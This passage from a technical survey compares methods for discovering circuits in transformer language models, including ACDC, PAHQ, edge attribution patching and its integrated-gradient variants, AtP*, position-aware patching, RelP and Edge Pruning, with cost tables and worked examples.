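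Wang and colleagues compared three versions of the search on GPT-2 small using the "John and Mary" task. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a method separates the edges of a circuit that earlier researchers had mapped by hand from all other edges. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column reports a separate test of faithfulness.

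| Search | Time (min:s) | GPU memory | AUC | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC at 32 bits | 99:18 | 6.23 GB | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ACDC with plain 8-bit rounding | 27:47 | 4.15 GB | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PAHQ | 20:36 | 4.24 GB | 0.96 | 0.85 |

PAHQ was 4.8 times as fast as ACDC and used about a third less memory. Faithfulness fell more than AUC did. The AUC figure is uncertain by a few hundredths, since a second table gives 0.93 for what seems to be the same 8-bit setting.

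Ordinary ACDC's score of 0.98 is much higher than the 0.869 that Conmy and colleagues originally reported for the same task. The gap is wider when the measure is the model's preference for the right name, at 0.97 against 0.589. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. Their scores for two rival methods on this task are within 0.02 of the original ones, so the discrepancy is specific to ACDC.

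The data may be one cause, since Wang and colleagues describe 1,000 varied examples, whereas Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts with a single pattern. But new data should have changed the rival methods' scores too, unless Wang and colleagues took those from the original paper. The algorithm may be another cause. Wang and colleagues' main text gives ACDC's usual rule, but their pseudocode scores every edge against the same graph before removing any, and measures the change at the receiving head instead of the output. Either way, the comparison between PAHQ and ACDC is still informative if both used the same set-up, but the comparison with other methods is much less reliable.

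The pseudocode also repeats the full clean and corrupted runs for every edge. If the actual program does this, storing the results of those two runs would reduce the passes per test from three to one, and both versions of the search could be considerably faster than the table suggests.

An appendix reports PAHQ results on larger models, with several edges in each batch. The circuit's KL divergence from the full model was 0.85 for GPT-2 medium, 0.93 for GPT-2 large and 0.88 for GPT-2 XL. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every edge from gradients, produced circuits with divergences between 3.2 and 3.9. On GPT-2 small, ordinary ACDC reached 0.79, and Conmy and colleagues measured 0.44 for the circuit mapped by hand.

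These results show that the method still works on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the appendix gives no running times, so the time saved there is unknown. It also omits circuit sizes, which matter because a larger circuit usually has a lower divergence. Wang and colleagues considered ordinary ACDC too slow to run on these models, so there is no way to tell how much accuracy is lost to rounding and batching.

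For knowledge circuits, the same speedup would cut Yao and colleagues' one to two days per relation to between five and ten hours. Nobody has shown this yet, since none of the three tasks in *PAHQ* is factual recall. The method also preserves precision better for attention heads than for MLPs. It would test an edge that starts at MLP17, where the model combines "France" with "language", at 16 bits instead of 32.

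### Pruning heads before patching

In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of tests instead. Their method, Accelerated Path Patching, first discards attention heads that seem irrelevant to the task, then runs path patching on the rest. The first stage removed 56 per cent of the heads on average. Because the number of edges between heads grows with the square of the number of heads, keeping 44 per cent of the heads leaves about 19 per cent of those edges.

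The first stage adapts FLAP, a pruning method that others designed to make models smaller. FLAP needs only a few forward passes. It scores each head by the size of its weights and activations and removes the heads with the lowest scores. Heads that respond only to a particular pattern in the text can score low, even if the task depends on them. Andersen and colleagues therefore added a contrastive version, which multiplies the size of each weight by the difference between the activations on the clean and the corrupted prompts:

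score = |W| × ‖X_clean − X_corrupted‖

A head that behaves the same way on both prompts scores close to zero. Some of these heads are still essential, such as those that always attend to the previous token, so the program keeps every head that either version selects. It stops removing heads just before a "cliff", a point at which removing more makes performance drop sharply.

Pruning alone leaves too many heads. On a gendered-pronoun task in GPT-2 small, path patching found a circuit of 5 heads, while pruning needed 87 heads with ordinary FLAP and 38 with the contrastive version to reach similar performance. Path patching then narrows down the heads that remain after pruning.

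Andersen and colleagues tested the combination on five tasks and four models, the largest being Qwen2.5-7B. It needed 60 to 93 per cent less computation than path patching on the full model. The circuits restored on average 70 per cent of the full model's preference for the right answer, compared with 76 per cent for ordinary path patching.

Some losses were much larger than the averages. On the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2 large, ordinary path patching found 193 heads, which restored 93 per cent of the preference. The accelerated version found fewer than half of them and restored 68 per cent. Pruning had already discarded nearly half of the 193, and later tests could not recover them. On the pronoun task in the same model, however, the accelerated version kept 23 heads instead of 73 and performed slightly better, so some of the heads in the original circuit were probably unnecessary.

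The current method is poorly suited to knowledge circuits. It covers only attention heads, so in the example about France, the graph would have no node for MLP17. Andersen and colleagues acknowledge that factual recall relies heavily on MLPs. They say that FLAP can also handle MLPs and that the same kind of pruning could precede ACDC, but they leave both to future work.

Like patching, the contrastive score can miss relation heads, because they score low when both prompts test the same relation. These heads then stay in the search only if ordinary FLAP keeps them.

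### Shortlisting edges with a cheap score

A more general approach is to score every edge quickly and ablate only the highest-scoring ones. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP) and recommended running it first, then running ACDC on the edges that remain. EAP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole graph. In GPT-2 medium, a shortlist of 5 per cent would contain about 11,600 edges. At Yao and colleagues' average speed, ACDC could test these in one to two and a half hours instead of one to two days. The true time might be longer, because that average probably includes many edges that ACDC skipped, and it would skip fewer on the shortlist.

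The second stage is useful because the EAP scores are often wrong. In a transformer that completes descriptions of Python functions, Syed and colleagues found that the scores explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the measured effects of patching. Running ACDC on the shortlist recovered the known circuit more accurately than EAP alone. But this result comes from a single task in a model with only four layers and 1,377 edges, where a full search is quick anyway.

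Ablating the shortlisted edges can rule out those that scored too high, but it won't recover any that scored too low to be shortlisted. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for such omissions among components, rather than edges, in models with up to 12 billion parameters. They found two common causes. First, an attention head that already gives nearly all its weight to one token hardly reacts to small changes, so its gradient is close to zero even if a full replacement would have a large effect. Second, a component's direct effect on the output may nearly cancel its effect through later layers, so a small error in either estimate can make the total look negligible.

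Kramár and colleagues corrected the scores for both problems and devised a check on what the shortlist leaves out. The check patches random groups of the rejected components and measures each group's combined effect. If the effects are consistently small, it can put a statistical limit on how large any missed effect is likely to be. The same method should work for edges, and it needs far fewer runs than testing each one separately.

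How generous should the shortlist be? Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, offer some evidence from GPT-2 small. Their first stage is EAP. The second is edge pruning, which does not ablate edges one by one but trains a mask that decides which ones to keep. All three methods in their comparison removed about 94 per cent of the edges in the "John and Mary" task:

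| Method | Time | Accuracy against the circuit mapped by hand |
|---|---|---|
| EAP alone | 4 s | 0.698 |
| Edge pruning alone | 2,921 s | 0.772 |
| EAP, then edge pruning | 1,579 s | 0.759 |

Shortlisting edges with EAP before edge pruning took 46 per cent less time than edge pruning alone and lost little accuracy. It also kept a group of heads that stop the model from repeating the wrong name. EAP alone had missed some of these because each has a low individual score, but the combined method kept them because Gu and colleagues set a very low threshold for the shortlist. A shortlist should therefore be several times larger than the expected circuit. ACDC might gain more than edge pruning from the same shortlist, since its running time falls roughly in proportion to the number of edges it no longer tests.

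A program can also use a limited number of ablations to correct the scores of components it does not ablate. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, the estimates for many components err in the same direction. They measured a sample of components exactly, took the median error and shifted all the remaining estimates by that amount. For the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with spending the same time measuring the components with the highest scores.

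Errors also recur across prompts, so a component that scores too low for one fact will probably score too low for others. On factual completion, corrections learned from a separate set of prompts reduced the error in attention heads' average effects by 75 to 79 per cent. Zhang and colleagues estimate that learning such corrections becomes worthwhile within a few thousand prompts, far more than the 20 facts in the sample command for knowledge circuits. They also warn that a circuit may not be faithful even if its components were each scored accurately.

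*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes a similar procedure whose second stage uses no ablation. The procedure scores all heads with little compute, flags the estimates that look unreliable, and uses a more exact method, which also uses gradients, to recalculate only those.

### Why a fivefold saving is not enough

Doubling both the number of layers and the number of heads per layer gives a model about 16 times as many edges. Even if each pass took no longer, PAHQ would take more than three times as long on the larger model as ordinary ACDC takes on the smaller one. If the time per pass grew eightfold, in proportion to the arithmetic, it would take about 27 times as long. Just going from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium multiplies the number of edges by seven, a larger factor than PAHQ's speedup.

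Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHQ makes analyzing moderately larger models more feasible but does not "fundamentally solve the scalability challenge". They describe the growth in cost as exponential, although the number of edges grows only quadratically. Even with quadratic growth, the challenge remains for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

Combining methods speeds up the search, but not enough to offset the extra computation that a much larger model could need. If caching the early layers made the search three times as fast, and PAHQ and pruning each made it five times as fast, together they would make it 75 times as fast, provided that the savings did not overlap. A 7-billion-parameter model has 49 times as many edges as GPT-2 small and about 60 times as many parameters, so a full search could need nearly 3,000 times as much computation as it does for GPT-2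 small.

Ablating a fixed shortlist of 10,000 edges takes 10,000 tests whatever the size of the model, although each test takes longer in a larger one. But if the graph has 1.6 million edges, the shortlist excludes more than 99 per cent of them based only on the quick-to-compute score.

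## Estimating every edge at once from gradients

The scores used to shortlist edges usually come from edge attribution patching (EAP), which assumes that the model's response to each patch is linear. Where the response is nonlinear, the estimate can be far too high or too low, which makes the shortlist less reliable. Most later methods try to correct this error.

### The effect of one patch as a straight line

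Take an edge from component u to component v. Write z_u for the output of u on the clean prompt and z′_u for its output on the corrupted prompt. The input to v is a sum, so patching the edge swaps one term and shifts that input by exactly z′_u − z_u. Let x_v be the original input, and let M be the metric, for example the log-probability of "French", as a function of that input. The true effect of the patch is

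effect(u → v) = M(x_v + z′_u − z_u) − M(x_v)

Measuring this takes a forward pass. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates it instead, by replacing the function with a straight line that has the same slope at x_v. The slope is the gradient ∇_v M, a vector that gives the change in M for a small increase in each entry of v's input. The estimate is then

effect(u → v) ≈ (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v M

The dot denotes a dot product, summed over all token positions. The estimate is exact if M changes in proportion to the size of the patch. Otherwise, the error depends on the patch's size and how sharply M curves as the patch grows.

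Nanda proposed the idea in *Attribution Patching*, applied it mainly to single components, and noted that it extends to any pair of them. It worked fairly well for small parts of the model, such as the output of one head, but badly for the whole residual stream. Nanda patched clean values into the corrupted run and took the gradient on that run. Syed and colleagues used the idea to search for circuits and patched corrupted values into the clean run instead, as ACDC does.

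### Why three passes are enough

The formula uses every component's output on both prompts, which two forward passes provide. It also uses the gradient at every component's input. A single backward pass computes all of these gradients, because it works from the metric back towards the input embedding and builds each gradient from those of later components.

It might seem that each edge needs its own gradient. But all edges into the same input share one, because adding a small vector to a sum has the same effect whichever term it goes into. With separate query, key and value inputs, GPT-2 medium has 409 components that send edges and 1,177 inputs that receive them. The program needs 409 differences and 1,177 gradients to score all 231,877 edges:

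1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every component's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and subtract the clean outputs from the stored ones.
3. Run the backward pass. At each input, multiply the gradient by the stored difference for every earlier component that sends an edge there.
4. Average the scores over all pairs of prompts.
5. Rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keep the top n.

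Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, which brings the total to about four forward passes. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the multiplications in step 3 add the equivalent of roughly one more. Testing all 2.2 million edges of GPT-2 XL one at a time would take about 450,000 times as much computation.

EAP also works with zero ablation, which Yao and colleagues used for knowledge circuits. The corrupted output is then zero, so the score becomes −z_u · ∇_v M and no corrupted run is needed. Ranking edges by absolute value keeps those that work against the right answer, which Yao and colleagues delete because they use a signed score.

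EAP cannot use the KL divergence from the full model as its metric, though ACDC can. The divergence is never negative and equals zero on the unpatched clean run, so that run is its minimum. Every gradient there is zero, and EAP would therefore give every edge a score of zero. Syed and colleagues instead used task-specific metrics, such as the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

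In their original comparison, EAP matched circuits that earlier researchers had mapped by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. EAP's success surprised them because it only approximates the ablations that ACDC carries out, and the approximations were not very good. On the task about Python functions, EAP overstated the effects by about a factor of two. The errors they examined most closely involved edges from the input embedding. Errors that affect most edges alike can leave the ranking intact, which may explain part of the result. Agreement with a hand-mapped circuit is also a weaker test than it seemed in 2023, because the hand-mapped circuits are imperfect.

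Even with perfect estimates, EAP would not be equivalent to ACDC, because it scores each edge with the rest of the model intact and can therefore miss both of two heads that compensate for each other.

### When the slope misleads

A one-number example shows how the estimate fails. Suppose an edge carries the value a, and the metric is 3 · max(0, a − 1). The metric stays at zero until a reaches 1, then rises by 3 for each unit after that. On the clean prompt, a is 2 and the metric is 3. On the corrupted prompt, both are 0. Patching the edge therefore changes a by −2 and the metric by −3.

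| Where the program takes the slope | Slope | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| At the clean value, a = 2 | 3 | −6 |
| At the corrupted value, a = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the whole path from 2 to 0 | 1.5 | −3 |

The straight line from the clean value keeps falling after the real metric has levelled off at zero, so the estimate is twice the true effect. At the corrupted value, the metric is flat, so the edge seems to have no effect, although it controls the metric completely. A region like this, where further changes to the input make almost no difference, is called saturated.

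EAP would overestimate this edge's effect because it takes the slope at the clean value. If the two prompts swapped roles, it would miss the edge. Missing an edge is the worse error when building a shortlist, because later ablation cannot recover an edge that was left off.

The average over the path gives the right answer for any smooth function, and for one with a few kinks like this one, because the slopes along a path add up to the total change. Integrated gradients, an older method for finding which parts of an input matter to a prediction, uses this fact.

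### Averaging gradients between the two prompts

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined the two methods as EAP-IG. It gives each edge the score

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v L(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), summed over k = 1, …, m

Here e and e′ are the input embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, L is the loss (usually the metric with its sign reversed), and m is the number of steps. Each step runs the model on a blend of the two prompts' embeddings. Halfway between "Angela Merkel" and "Bill Gates", for example, the input vectors correspond to no actual name. With m = 1, the model runs only on the clean prompt, and the method is the same as EAP.

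A few steps only approximate the average. If *a* followed the blend exactly in the example above, five steps would take the slope at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The average slope would be 1.8 and the estimate −3.6, much closer to −3 than EAP's −6.

Blending the embeddings lets all edges share the same m runs, but the average is then no longer guaranteed to equal the effect of patching an edge, because the value that edge carries deep inside the model may not change linearly as the input does. Blending each component's own output would match the theory more closely. However, a change in one layer alters every later layer, so the program would have to treat the layers one at a time, with m runs for each. Hanna and colleagues tested a version of this method that others had proposed. It found circuits about as faithful as those of EAP-IG, but the compute it needed grew with the depth of the model.

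In their other measurements on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's errors were about as large as EAP's, but its scores correlated more strongly with the measured effects on all six tasks, always above 0.8. EAP-IG also agreed better with real patching on roughly the top 50 edges, though not on the ranking as a whole. It seems to help mainly by finding the few edges essential to a circuit.

One of the six tasks is close to factual recall. The clean prompt is "Tirana, the capital of", which the model should complete with "Albania", and the corrupted prompt names another capital, such as Brasilia. Hanna and colleagues measured faithfulness on a scale where 0 is the model's performance on the corrupted prompts and 1 is its performance on the clean ones. On this task, EAP-IG scored at least 0.2 higher than EAP at every circuit size. The gap was also large on a task that requires naming a category, such as "gems"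 after "diamonds, and other". With 2,000 edges, EAP recovered only about half of the model's performance on that task, while EAP-IG with KL divergence recovered all of it. EAP-IG can use KL divergence because the gradient is not zero on the blended prompts.

In principle, EAP-IG takes m times as long as EAP, where m is the number of steps. Hanna and colleagues chose m = 5 after finding that three steps were almost always enough and two were not. Integrated gradients normally needs between 20 and 300 steps. One explanation they give for the difference is that the clean and corrupted prompts are very similar, whereas integrated gradients usually starts from an empty input such as a black image. Five steps may therefore be too few when EAP-IG is combined with zero ablation, so it is worth testing more before relying on five.

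A simpler method, which averages just two gradients, one from the clean prompt and one from the corrupted prompt, did nearly as well. It fell behind EAP-IG on only one of the six tasks, subject-verb agreement. In the example above, it would give exactly −3. It would fail for a response that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

Building a circuit from the n highest-scoring edges can leave some components with no path to the output, whose edges then do nothing. Hanna and colleagues instead start at the output and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit, so every component they add can influence the output. They then delete any components that receive no input.

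### Saturated attention and the choice of path

Flat regions in a transformer are most common in attention. An attention head uses the softmax function to turn its scores for the available tokens into weights that add up to 1. Suppose a head gives 99.9 per cent of its weight to "France", and a patch lowers the score for that token by 10. The weight falls to about 4 per cent, but the slope at 99.9 per cent is only 0.001, so the straight line predicts a fall of one percentage point.

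AtP*, the method of Kramár and colleagues, avoids this by computing the softmax step exactly. For each patched query or key, it computes the new attention weights and multiplies the change in each weight by the gradient at that weight. The linear approximation then applies only to the part of the model after the softmax. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt that asks which country Barcelona is in, this correction accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking of queries, keys and values.

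Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, change the path instead. For one edge in GPT-2 small, they found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path that EAP-IG follows. With five steps, some of the gradients therefore say little about the edge. EAP-GP starts at the clean input and chooses each next point by asking which small change would bring the model's output closest to its output on the corrupted prompt. If γ_j is the current point and G(γ_j) the model's output there, the next point is

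γ_(j+1) = γ_j − g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of ‖G(γ_j) − G(corrupted)‖²

The program then averages the gradients of the loss at these points, as in EAP-IG. Finding the points takes extra forward and backward passes. The following results are for GPT-2 small on an Nvidia A40, with circuits that keep 2.5 per cent of the edges. In the year task, the model must complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year.

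| Method | "John and Mary" task, faithfulness | Time | Year task, faithfulness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

The gain on the first task is large, and nearly four minutes is still short. On capital cities, Zhang and colleagues found only a slight advantage over EAP-IG, so the extra time may not help much with knowledge circuits. Using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse.

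The gain is more convincing than the explanation for it, because flat stretches do not distort an accurate average. In the example with the metric 3 · max(0, a − 1), half of the path is flat, and leaving out that half would bring back the wrong answer of −6. EAP-GP also multiplies the average gradient by the full difference between the two outputs, whereas an exact calculation along a curved path would multiply each gradient by its own step. Its scores are therefore better for ranking edges than for estimating the effect of patching them.

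### Effects that cancel

Suppose a component's direct effect on the right answer is +1.00 and its indirect effect, through later layers, is −0.90, for a total of +0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent, giving −0.99, the estimated total is +0.01, a tenth of the true value.

The second part of AtP*, called GradDrop, handles this by running the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer. This removes some of the indirect routes, so their effects no longer cancel the direct effect as closely. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of the estimates. On the Barcelona prompt, it found the most important neurons that the plain method had missed. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

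GradDrop needs 24 extra backward passes for GPT-2 medium, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results. The benefit shrinks when a study averages over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt pair. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* method for single pairs. For a set of prompts, which is what a circuit for a whole relation requires, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons. AtP* scores components, but Kramár and colleagues also explain how to extend it to edges.

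Scores can also cancel between token positions. EAP adds up an edge's score over the whole prompt, so an edge with +100 at one position and −95 at another ends up with 5. The sum can also favour an edge that matters slightly everywhere over one that matters greatly in one place. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues measured both problems in GPT-2 small on the "John and Mary" task (*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, 2025). Preventing cancellation changed 17.1 per cent of the edges in the top 1 per cent, and ranking by the largest score at any position changed 17.5 per cent. Rankings from different samples of prompts differed by less than 4 per cent, so chance does not explain these figures.

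Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores every edge separately at each position. It also adds edges between positions to represent attention, the only step that moves information from one position to another. For each head, PEAP calculates exactly, softmax included, how the output at one position would change if the query there, or the key or value at an earlier position, came from the corrupted prompt. It then multiplies this change by the gradient at the head's output. The number of edges between positions grows with the square of the prompt's length, so PEAP suits short factual prompts better than long passages.

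Prompts of different lengths cause another difficulty. "France" is one token but "Bosnia and Herzegovina" is several, so the last word of the subject falls at different positions. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema that divides every prompt into the same labelled spans. For a fact, these might be the relation, the subject and the final word. Their method adds up the scores within each span, then averages them over prompts. A language model can write and apply the schema. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human-written schemas, provided that the language model was also given information about which tokens mattered most to the model under study.

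On the year task, PEAP reached similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges than EAP, and its circuits were also smaller on two tasks in Llama-3-8B. Part of this difference arises because a circuit without positions has to include each of its edges at every position. For knowledge circuits, the main limitation is that the spans must come in the same order, so "The official language of France is" and "France's official language is" would need separate searches.

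### Errors from the rest of the network

Even when the first step after a patch is computed exactly, every later layer is still approximated linearly. *When Attribution Patching Lies* argues that these layers cause most of the error. In three model families, the whole network's response curved 2 to 66 times as strongly as the patched neuron's activation function alone. The two curvatures were almost uncorrelated, and corrections based on the neuron's own curve made the estimates worse than no correction.

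This evidence is a weaker objection to AtP* than it may appear, because it concerns nonlinearity inside MLP neurons, while AtP* recalculates the softmax in full and does not rely on its local curvature.

The correction that *When Attribution Patching Lies* proposes adds the next term of the Taylor expansion:

effect ≈ δ · ∇M + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the component's output, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. The program computes the product Hδ with a second backward pass through the first one, without building H. For large patches, it splits δ into several steps and corrects each separately. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. The study estimates that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models of this size. That figure does not apply to EAP-IG, which uses the same runs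 for all edges.

The new term helps only where the response curves smoothly. In the example with the metric 3 · max(0, a − 1), the curvature at a = 2 is zero, so a single correction would leave the estimate at −6. Computation is a more practical concern, because the formula treats one component at a time. It needs one forward and two backward passes, which take about as much computation as five forward passes, while patching the component takes only one forward pass. The correction therefore saves computation only if a program can share those passes among many components, and it is hard to see how it would work for hundreds of thousands of edges.

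Relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, introduced, costs no more than EAP. It keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a prediction back through a network. The backward pass treats certain quantities as constants:

- **Layer normalisation:** the factor that rescales the vector.
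- **Activation functions:** the factor that decides how much of a neuron's input gets through. The usual function in GPT-2 multiplies the input x by a number Φ(x) between 0 and 1, and RelP uses Φ(x) itself in place of the true slope.
- **Attention:** the weights that a head gives to each token.

These rules make the backward pass less sensitive to sharp local bends. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the scores with real patching on 100 pairs of "John and Mary" prompts in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large, the correlation with real patching was 0.956 for RelP, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. In a separate test on Pythia-70M features, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps.

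An improvement for MLPs should be valuable for factual recall, which relies heavily on them. The gains for attention were smaller, and the attention rule can miss edges. It treats the attention weights as constant, so no signal flows back to the queries and keys that produce them, and an edge that affects only where a head attends would score zero. In the circuit for the official language of France, Yao and colleagues suspect that L7H14 switches on the mover head L14H7. If it does so through the query, RelP with this rule would miss the connection. Researchers also have to choose the rules again for each new model architecture.

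The next table compares the compute each method needs for one pair of prompts in GPT-2 medium. A backward pass counts as two forward passes, and the multiplications for each edge are left out. The figure for EAP-GP is based on its running time relative to EAP's.

| Method | Passes | Equivalent in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| EAP or RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 4 |
| Average of clean and corrupted gradients | 2 forward, 2 backward | 6 |
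| Attribution patching with exact softmax | as EAP, plus less than 2 forward | under 6 |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | 6 forward, 5 backward | 16 |
| AtP* in full | as the exact softmax version, plus up to 24 backward | 30 to 54 |
| EAP-GP, 5 steps | – | about 75 |
| ACDC | one forward for each edge it tests | up to 231,877 |

Even the slowest of these estimates takes less than a thousandth of the time of a full ACDC search, so the time saved by choosing EAP over EAP-IG is rarely worth the loss of accuracy. EAP-IG with five steps is a sensible default for a first attempt at a knowledge circuit, because its advantage on capitals and categories is large and it needs no model-specific rules.

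### Minutes instead of weeks

Yao and colleagues have since added EAP-IG to the code repository for their knowledge circuits. According to its instructions, a run on LLaMA2-7B-Chat takes three to four minutes on a single GPU and needs about 57 GB of GPU memory. At that rate, finding circuits for all 47 relations in their dataset would take about three hours. A full ACDC search for just one relation in a model of this size would take at least one to two weeks at the speed of their original experiments. Wu and Barez saw a similar drop in GPT-2 large, from hours to seconds.

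Scoring edges may no longer be the slowest step. When Hanna and colleagues repeated their experiments on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, testing the circuits for faithfulness took longer than finding them. They limited these tests to 100 examples per task.

Memory is now a harder limit than time on the search itself, because a program that runs out of memory stops before it finishes. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 13 GB at two bytes per number and 27 GB at four, so at least half of the 57 GB must have held something else.

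Much of the memory holds the intermediate results of every layer, which the program has to keep until the backward pass has used them. EAP, like edge ablation, has to store the output of each component separately. A straightforward program also gives each head separate copies of its query, key and value inputs so that it can get a gradient for each. In a model of this size, these copies take about 25 MB per token position.

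The program can use less memory by running for longer. Scores are averages over prompts, so it can process a few prompts at a time and add up the results, and EAP-IG can run its steps one after another. Neither changes the scores. The program can also use each gradient as soon as the backward pass produces it and then discard it. But the weights and at least one complete prompt still have to fit in memory.

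This becomes difficult in larger models. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 GB for its weights at two bytes per number, more than an 80 GB data-centre GPU can hold. With 80 layers of 64 heads and vectors of 8,192 numbers, the model also produces about 85 MB of separate component outputs per token position, ten times as much as the smaller model. The outputs for a 1,000-token passage would fill another such GPU.

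Dividing the model more finely has a similar effect. GPT-2 medium has 4.6 billion edges between neurons, which would take decades to ablate one by one. Gradients would avoid that, but storing a four-byte score for each edge would take 18 GB, over ten times as much as the model's weights.

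## Trained masks, decomposition, regression and feature graphs

EAP and its variants can miss two heads that do the same job, and ACDC catches such pairs only by testing edges one after another. Another method trains a mask over the whole graph to choose all the edges together. Others follow one component's contribution forward through the model, or look for statistical dependencies in recorded activations. A more ambitious approach first rewrites the model in terms of features that are easier to interpret, then computes the connections between them directly.

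### Training a gate for every edge

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treat the search as an optimisation problem. Edge Pruning leaves the model's weights alone and gives each edge j → i a gate z_ji between 0 and 1. The receiving component then gets

input to i = Σ [z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · y′_j], summed over every earlier component j

Here y_j is the output of component j on the clean prompt and y′_j is its output on the corrupted one. A gate of 1 leaves the edge unchanged, and a gate of 0 patches it. At 0.3, the edge carries 30 per cent of the clean value and 70 per cent of the corrupted one. Because the gates can take any value between 0 and 1, the program can compute a gradient for each and adjust them all at once.

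Training minimises the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty for having too many open gates. If s is the current sparsity (the share of edges removed) and t is the target, the penalty is

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

The program raises t steadily over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps. It also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ as it goes to keep the sparsity from falling behind the target.

A gate that settles at 0.5 is of little use because a circuit either includes an edge or doesn't. So during training, the program adds random noise to each gate, stretches the result to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, and clips it to between 0 and 1, so that many gates are exactly 0 or 1. Each component also has a gate, which multiplies the gates of all its outgoing edges. Without these component gates, high sparsity was hard to reach during training. After training, the program rounds every gate to 0 or 1.

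The running time depends on the number of training steps and the time per step, and only indirectly on the number of edges. Each step needs a clean run, a corrupted run, a gated run and a backward pass, which together take about as much computation as five forward passes. Training for 3,000 steps therefore takes the equivalent of about 15,000 forward passes on batches of 32 prompts. In GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, that is not much less than ACDC needs. The advantage over ACDC grows with model size, because a larger graph does not need proportionally more steps.

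Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on GPT-2 small with a version of the "John and Mary" task that uses 30 sentence patterns. Each circuit left out about 96.6 per cent of the edges, and each search ran on one Nvidia H100 GPU. A lower KL divergence means a more faithful circuit.

| Method | 200 examples, KL | Time | 400 examples, KL | Time | 100,000 examples, KL | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
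| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 h | 0.88 | 11.3 h | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.66 | 43 s | 3.78 | 3.4 h |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 min | 0.22 | 49 min | 0.20 | 51 min |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of about 0.69, so at this size only Edge Pruning found a circuit that did better than guessing. It also matched the faithfulness of one of ACDC's larger circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges. These scores come from held-out test prompts, which earlier comparisons usually did not use. The methods' scores were much closer on a version of the task with a single sentence pattern and on the pronoun task, where local estimates may be good enough.

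In the last column, with 100,000 examples, EAP appears to be four times slower than Edge Pruning, although both need a similar number of passes per example. EAP took 0.12 seconds per example and Edge Pruning 0.03, probably because the EAP program used smaller batches. EAP also gained nothing from the extra examples, so it didn't need so many. The more useful finding is that Edge Pruning can learn from a large and varied set of prompts in almost no extra time.

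#### A circuit in a model with 13 billion parameters

Bhaskar and colleagues then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges. This total matches the formula given earlier without the edges from the input embedding. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They trained one circuit on prompts with an instruction and another on prompts with three solved examples.

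| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Trained on instruction prompts | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Trained on prompts with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges found in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit uses less than 0.04 per cent of the edges and comes within three percentage points of the full model on its own type of prompt. However, each circuit's answer differs from the full model's on about one prompt in ten. The large overlap between the circuits suggests that the model uses much of the same mechanism in both settings.

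Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100s, or roughly 1,100 GPU-hours, and used 600 GB of CPU memory. A search over individual edges is therefore possible at this scale, but few researchers have the compute to repeat it for 47 relations. The run needs so many GPUs partly because storing every component's output separately, as edge ablation also does, takes a lot of memory.

#### Different runs find different circuits

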